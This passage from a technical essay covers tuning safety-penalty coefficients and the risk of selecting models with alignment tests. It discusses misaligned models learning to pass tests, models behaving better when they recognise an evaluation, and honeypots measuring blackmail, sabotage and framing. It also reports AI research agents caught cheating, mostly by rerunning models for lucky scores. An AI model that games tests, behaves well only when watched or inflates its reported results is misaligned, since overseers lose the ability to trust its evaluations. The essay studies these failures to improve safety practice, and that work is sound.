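Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser, AdamW, hides the effect of β. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so multiplying the whole loss by ten hardly changes the steps. Changing β also alters the balance between the two parts of the loss, but the effect can still disappear if one part dominates. For example, if the CAT loss has a gradient of −1 for some weight and the penalty has a gradient of 100, the total is 19 at β = 0.2 and 99 at β = 1. After the division, both totals lead to a step of about the same size in the same direction.

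This explanation is plausible for the embedding weights. The penalty depends only on them and sums thousands of squared differences, so its gradient may well be much larger than that of the CAT loss. If so, β = 0.2 is already too large for the sweep to show where the penalty starts to matter. Values such as 0.001 and 0.01 would be more informative than 0.6 and 0.8.

The most important missing value is β = 0. Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT, compared with 0.5 in the CAT baseline. On Vicuna, ER-CAT's win rate was 65.1% and CAT's was 36.7%, while GCG succeeded slightly more often against ER-CAT. Lowering the weight on the adversarial loss might have had the same effect without the penalty. A run with a weight of 0.1 and β = 0 would have separated the two changes. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded 15.6% of the time against ER-CAT and 23.6%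 against CAT. A lower weight on the adversarial loss would not normally make a model more robust, so the penalty may have helped there.

Kaczér and colleagues report another flat sweep, this one with a no-penalty baseline. They tested LDIFS, which penalises the distance between the new and original models' internal activations. On the Legal data, general misalignment was 25.3% without the penalty and stayed between 25.3% and 26.9% as the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 1.0. In-domain learning hardly changed either. They concluded that LDIFS has almost no effect on emergent misalignment. That is true for the range they tried, but a penalty that changes neither harmful behaviour nor learning may just be too weak. Runs at 10 and 100 would have tested this.

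A flat sweep can therefore have several causes, which call for different checks:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The penalty is too weak throughout the range, or a bug has disabled it | Compare with a run at zero, then raise the coefficient until training fails |
| The penalty already has its full effect at the lowest value | Compare with a run at zero, then try values 10 and 100 times smaller |
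| The optimiser cancels the change in scale | Record each part of the loss and its gradient, and compare how far the weights move |
| The effect is smaller than the noise | Repeat the lowest and highest values with new seeds and more prompts |
| The coefficient affects something the sweep didn't measure | Add measures such as coherence or another kind of attack |

If these checks find nothing wrong with a flat sweep, the engineer can choose any value in the range, and a small error in the coefficient won't matter.

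### From small models to large ones

Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it on one with 32 billion parameters. General misalignment fell from 40.83% to 5.83% on the Legal data, a reduction of 86%, and by at least 92% on the other three datasets. Judging by the published percentages, the 5.83% represents 14 misaligned answers out of only 240, so the true reduction on the Legal data could be anywhere from about 76% to 92%.

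The penalty carried over reasonably well as a defence, but it blocked more learning in the larger model. The next table shows the in-domain misalignment that remained at λ = 0.1, as a share of the rate without the penalty.

| Dataset | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% | 41% |
| Legal | 40% | 24% |
| Medical | 69% | 59% |
| Security | 39% | 25% |

A smaller λ might have let the larger model learn better, but it would probably have prevented less misalignment. There is no KL sweep at 32 billion parameters, so the best balance at that size is unknown.

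Kaczér and colleagues did sweep a related setting at both sizes: the share of safe examples that their preferred defence, Interleaving++, mixes into the harmful training data. The method favours examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and it leaves out refusals. The share works much like a coefficient, since adding more examples gives the safe behaviour more weight in training. The table shows how much each share reduced general misalignment.

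| Safe examples added | Legal, 7B | Legal, 32B | Medical, 7B | Medical, 32B | Security, 7B | Security, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 49% | 29% |
| 5% | 97% | 90% | 93% | 78% | 95% | 86% |
| 20% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

With 7 billion parameters, adding 5% safe data gives a reduction of more than 90% on all three datasets. With 32 billion, 5% is not enough on the Medical and Security data, but 20% is. These are single runs, but the larger model did worse at 1% and 5% on all three datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An engineer who tuned only on the small model would have added too little safe data for the larger one. The shortfall also depends on the task, since 5% gave a reduction of at least 92% on the Code data at both sizes.

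Other evidence on model size is less direct. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, applied adversarial training to models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute to become equally robust. This might suggest that a large model needs a weaker penalty, but the results for Interleaving++ suggest the opposite. A larger model may learn more from harmful examples as well as from safe ones. Without any defence, training on the Legal data made 41% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, compared with 25% for the smaller model. There is no simple rule for adjusting a coefficient to the size of a model.

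Whole training methods seem to carry over better than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, using models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the best method also improved a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, compared with no safety training. However, a method can remain useful when its settings are no longer the best ones, and this comparison did not include the same method at other coefficients.

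The small model's best penalty coefficient is therefore a starting point. The three-run check suggested earlier for inherited values would show whether the balance has shifted. For the KL penalty, the runs would be at 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. If three runs are too many, an adaptive multiplier can search for the coefficient within a single run, provided someone can state a sensible limit.

A coefficient that suits the large model must also work outside the test. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of the AI company Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The KL sweep measured general misalignment with 24 prompts based on eight questions. A λ that brings misalignment close to zero on those prompts may leave more of it in long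 conversations, or in tasks where the model acts on its own. Further training can also undo the benefit. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a small amount of training without the KL penalty made the misalignment spread again.

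## Choosing a coefficient by an alignment test

Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their KL penalty largely because it lowered a misalignment score. Such a score comes from an alignment test, a set of prompts or staged situations meant to reveal whether a model would deceive people, sabotage work or otherwise act against its developers' intentions. Developers care about how the model behaves after release, which the test can only sample. The model with the best score in a sweep may therefore be the best behaved, or the test may have missed its kind of misbehaviour.

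### Rejecting finished models

Some alignment researchers argue that adding a test to the training loss is very different from using it only to accept or reject finished models. In their example, a model is either aligned or misaligned. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time. The developer picks ideas at random, training and testing a model for each, until one passes.

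Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned and 90 of those pass too, so a model that passes is aligned with a probability of 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before · P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = 1/9 · 0.9/0.1 = 1.

The test raises the probability from 10% to 50%. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes.

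The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has odds of 1/99 · 2 of being aligned, a probability of about 2%. Several weak tests can make up for this if their errors are independent, but a model would have to pass seven tests of that quality to bring the probability above 50%.

### Putting the same test in the loss

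Now suppose the developer adds to the training loss a penalty for failing the test, and that every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and the shortest way to remove the penalty is to move to the nearby misaligned model that passes. An aligned model may be much further away. In the extreme case, every trained model passes, aligned or not, so a pass leaves the probability of alignment at 10%.

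This is a prediction about what training will produce, which Bayes' rule can't prove. Image classification provides a partial precedent. In the runs by Li and colleagues, TRADES at β = 1 lowered a penalty computed with gradient attacks, and the models scored well under PGD but below 5% under AutoAttack. For language models, *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that the outcome of training against deception detectors depends on how strong the KL and detector penalties are.

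### When training on the test might be better

Other researchers reply that Bayes' rule applies to both strategies, and that training on a test can change the share of aligned models as well as the reliability of the test. If training makes more models aligned, the gain may outweigh the damage to the test. The next table compares the original example with three invented outcomes of training on the test.

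| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass | Runs needed per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| In training, which only teaches models to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| In training, which also makes more models aligned | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
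| In training, with a smaller gain and less damage to the test | 25% | 90% | 30% | 50% | 2.2 |

If training on the test makes it useless, that training has to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50% to beat keeping the test for the end. The threshold rises with the starting share. If 45% of models are aligned to begin with, training on the test has to raise the share above 88%, which is what keeping the test for the end gives.

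A developer whose budget covers only three training runs, and who saves the test for the end, has a 55% chance that all three will fail. If the developer releases one of the failed models anyway, the chance that it is aligned is about 1%. With a budget that small, the developer may do better to improve the first run's odds of success.

When a test is used in training may also matter. Early on, a weak model may be unable to pass a test without behaving well, so training on the test could push it towards good values that then persist. A more capable model may learn to pass without otherwise changing. This would favour using some tests early and reserving others for the finished model. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how well early values survive later training.

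Both sides have a point. The original argument assumes that misaligned models can easily learn to pass the test, and the reply assumes that training on it might teach them more than how to pass. A developer can't tell from the arithmetic which assumption holds for a particular test.

### Retries when ideas fail together

The 50% figure also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently. But the ideas use similar data and models, and often come from the same people. Alignment may be easy enough that many of the ideas work, or so hard that almost none do.

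Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of all ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work, so a later pass is weaker evidence of alignment.

| Attempt on which a model first passes | Probability that it is aligned |
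|---|---|
| First | 50% |
| Second | 37% |
| Fourth | 16% |
| Sixth | 6% |

A developer who always keeps trying ideas until a model passes the test ends up with an aligned model only 18% of the time. If none of the ideas work, a misaligned model will still pass sooner or later. The developer can make better use of the failures by identifying and dropping bad ideas, or by concluding that the whole approach needs to change.

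### Selection pressure in a sweep

The runs in a coefficient sweep are less independent than a list of different ideas, because they share a method, a dataset and usually a starting model. The estimates below are based on assumed probabilities, not measurements of real models.

Suppose the models in a sweep are either all aligned or all misaligned, with the same 10% chance of being aligned. If one model passes the test, the probability rises to 50%. If the test made independent errors on each model, a second pass would raise it to 90% and five passes to 99.98%. But a test that misses a problem at λ = 0.1 will probably miss it at λ = 0.3 too. Suppose that after one pass, each further model passes 95% of the time if the models are aligned and 80% of the time if they are not. Each extra pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so two passes give a probability of 54% and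 five give 67%.

Choosing the best of k runs adds a limited amount of selection pressure. If a single run has probability p of producing a certain kind of model, such as a misaligned one with a perfect score, the chance that at least one of the k runs produces it is at most kp. (If the runs differ in their chances, p is their average.) An engineer can only choose a model that some run has produced, so selection makes any kind of model at most k times as likely as in a single run. Each doubling counts as one bit of selection, so the limit is log₂ k bits, which is 2.8 bits for a sweep of seven coefficients and 8.2 bits for 300 trials.

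If one run in 100,000 would produce such a model by chance, picking the best of seven runs selects one at most 0.007% of the time, and picking the best of 300 at most 0.3%. Gradient training, by contrast, can reach models that random runs would almost never produce, because each of its thousands of steps uses the slope of the loss to adjust every weight.

Searches that learn from earlier scores fall between choosing once at the end and training on the test. Choosing the best of 64 runs at the end gives at most 6 bits. If the engineer instead does eight rounds of eight runs, starting each round from the winner of the last, each round gives at most 3 bits. The total of up to 24 bits could make a rare kind of model up to 17 million times as likely as without selection. Bayesian optimisation also uses earlier scores to choose later trials. If those scores come from an alignment test, the search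 moves closer to training on the test, although it still gets far less information per run than a gradient provides.

Choosing from even a few runs is dangerous if misaligned models commonly pass the test. Suppose a method never produces an aligned model, and each run has an independent 10% chance of passing. A sweep of seven runs then has a 52% chance of at least one false pass. If neighbouring runs tend to pass or fail together, this chance is lower, but a false pass is more likely to appear alongside several others, which can be mistaken for confirmation.

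### A search guided by several tests

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how reliable alignment tests remain under this kind of search. For each of ten alignment failures, their AI agents proposed and trained roughly 150 methods, and could read one another's scores before choosing what to try next.

The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. When they optimised only one, the result did not generalise. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its total score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Using the geometric mean made it harder to win by exploiting a single test.

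Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents but used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they relied on Petri as the test that had played no part in the selection. In Petri, one AI model invents conversations to provoke misbehaviour and a judge model scores them. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every kind of failure and conversation length, and Petri results improved as the scores that guided the search rose.

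This is encouraging because it shows that a fairly long search can improve behaviour outside the tests it optimises. But the models were small and may have been less able than frontier models to recognise a test. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, this time optimising Petri scores directly. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Since Petri guided that search, the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the small models' Petri results.

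The agents' behavior also showed why attempts should be counted. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for its alignment failure, and the final ranking alone would not have revealed the extra attempt.

### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that closely resembled an alignment test. The test used honeypots, fictional situations that give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. It measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

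| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of honeypots, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those answers | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

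Training on similar honeypots nearly eliminated the misbehaviour on this test but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

The advice data had the same effect on the honeypot score with about 1/28 as many tokens. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they look quite different from the test. The model trained on these conversations also scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on a broader alignment assessment.

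The honeypot scores of the last two models in the table give no reason to prefer either model, but the broader assessment does separate them. Honeypots are a poor way to choose among models trained on similar cases, though they may still be a good test of models trained in other ways.

These results also give some support to the reply described above. Training can make a model more aligned without copying the test. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, the models became more aligned, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The safest proxies to train on may be those that teach general principles without making the model familiar with the tests.

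### Models that recognise a test

A test can also lose value even if nobody has trained on it, because a model may notice that it is being evaluated and behave better. This matters more if developers can't count on catching misbehaviour after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model in use are weakening.

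Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model is being tested. A model that is always aware but fully invariant would still give trustworthy results.

In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge model looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this figure doesn't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

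Researchers can answer that question by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes tests in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. In those cases, part of a good score came from the model recognising the test.

A sweep can mislead if the models' awareness of being tested varies with the coefficient. Suppose every model in a sweep misbehaves 20% of the time when it believes the situation is real and 2% of the time when it suspects a test. A model that suspects a test in half of the cases will score 11%. One that suspects a test in 95% of cases will score 2.9%, and the sweep will select it, although both would behave equally badly after release.

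An engineer can check for this by measuring awareness at every coefficient and repeating part of the test with awareness reduced. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased awareness. This precaution is sensible, but it also makes the awareness measure part of the selection. If the measure relies on what a model writes about being tested, the search may select for models that notice tests without mentioning it.

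### Rules to set before the sweep

An engineer who uses alignment tests to choose a coefficient should reserve at least one audit and not use it for any choice, including that of checkpoint, training data or method. This audit should differ from the other tests in more than its wording. Some of the hidden benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used contained new scenarios from a familiar source, such as unseen games from the same collection. Others used a new dataset or moved from plain text to tasks with tools. The more the reserved audit differs from the tests used for selection, the less likely it is to miss the same problems. Long conversations and tasks in which the model acts on its own would be good audits for a sweep scored on single questions.

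Some researchers would reserve their best tests for this final check and use weaker ones to guide the search. This makes sense when the final decision is whether to release a model. But weaker tests may lead the search to worse candidates, so more of them will fail the final check.

The log of runs should also include repeats with new seeds and earlier projects that used the same test. In the example with related ideas, a pass on the first attempt meant a 50% chance of alignment and a pass on the sixth meant 6%, so readers can't interpret a pass without knowing the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues had their agents describe each method in full before seeing its result, and a monitor checked the description against the code. In a small sweep, a dated log entry written before each run would serve the same purpose.

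Finally, the engineer needs to decide in advance which results would lead them to reject every setting. Otherwise they may choose the least bad model even if none is acceptable. For a sweep over a KL penalty, the rule might be to release nothing if the chosen model attempts sabotage even once in 3,000 audit trials, or if making it less aware that it is being tested doubles its rate of misbehaviour.

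The rule should also cover cases where the evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues rejected a method as harmful to general abilities only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass, and instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods. A safety rule of this form would approve a model somewhat worse than before because the test was small. It is safer to require evidence that the failure rate is below a limit, as Learn Then Test does.

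If the reserved audit rejects the chosen model, the engineer should change something that could plausibly have caused the failure, such as the training data or the method, rather than just try the neighbouring coefficient. The next attempt also needs a fresh audit, just as it would need a fresh final test set.
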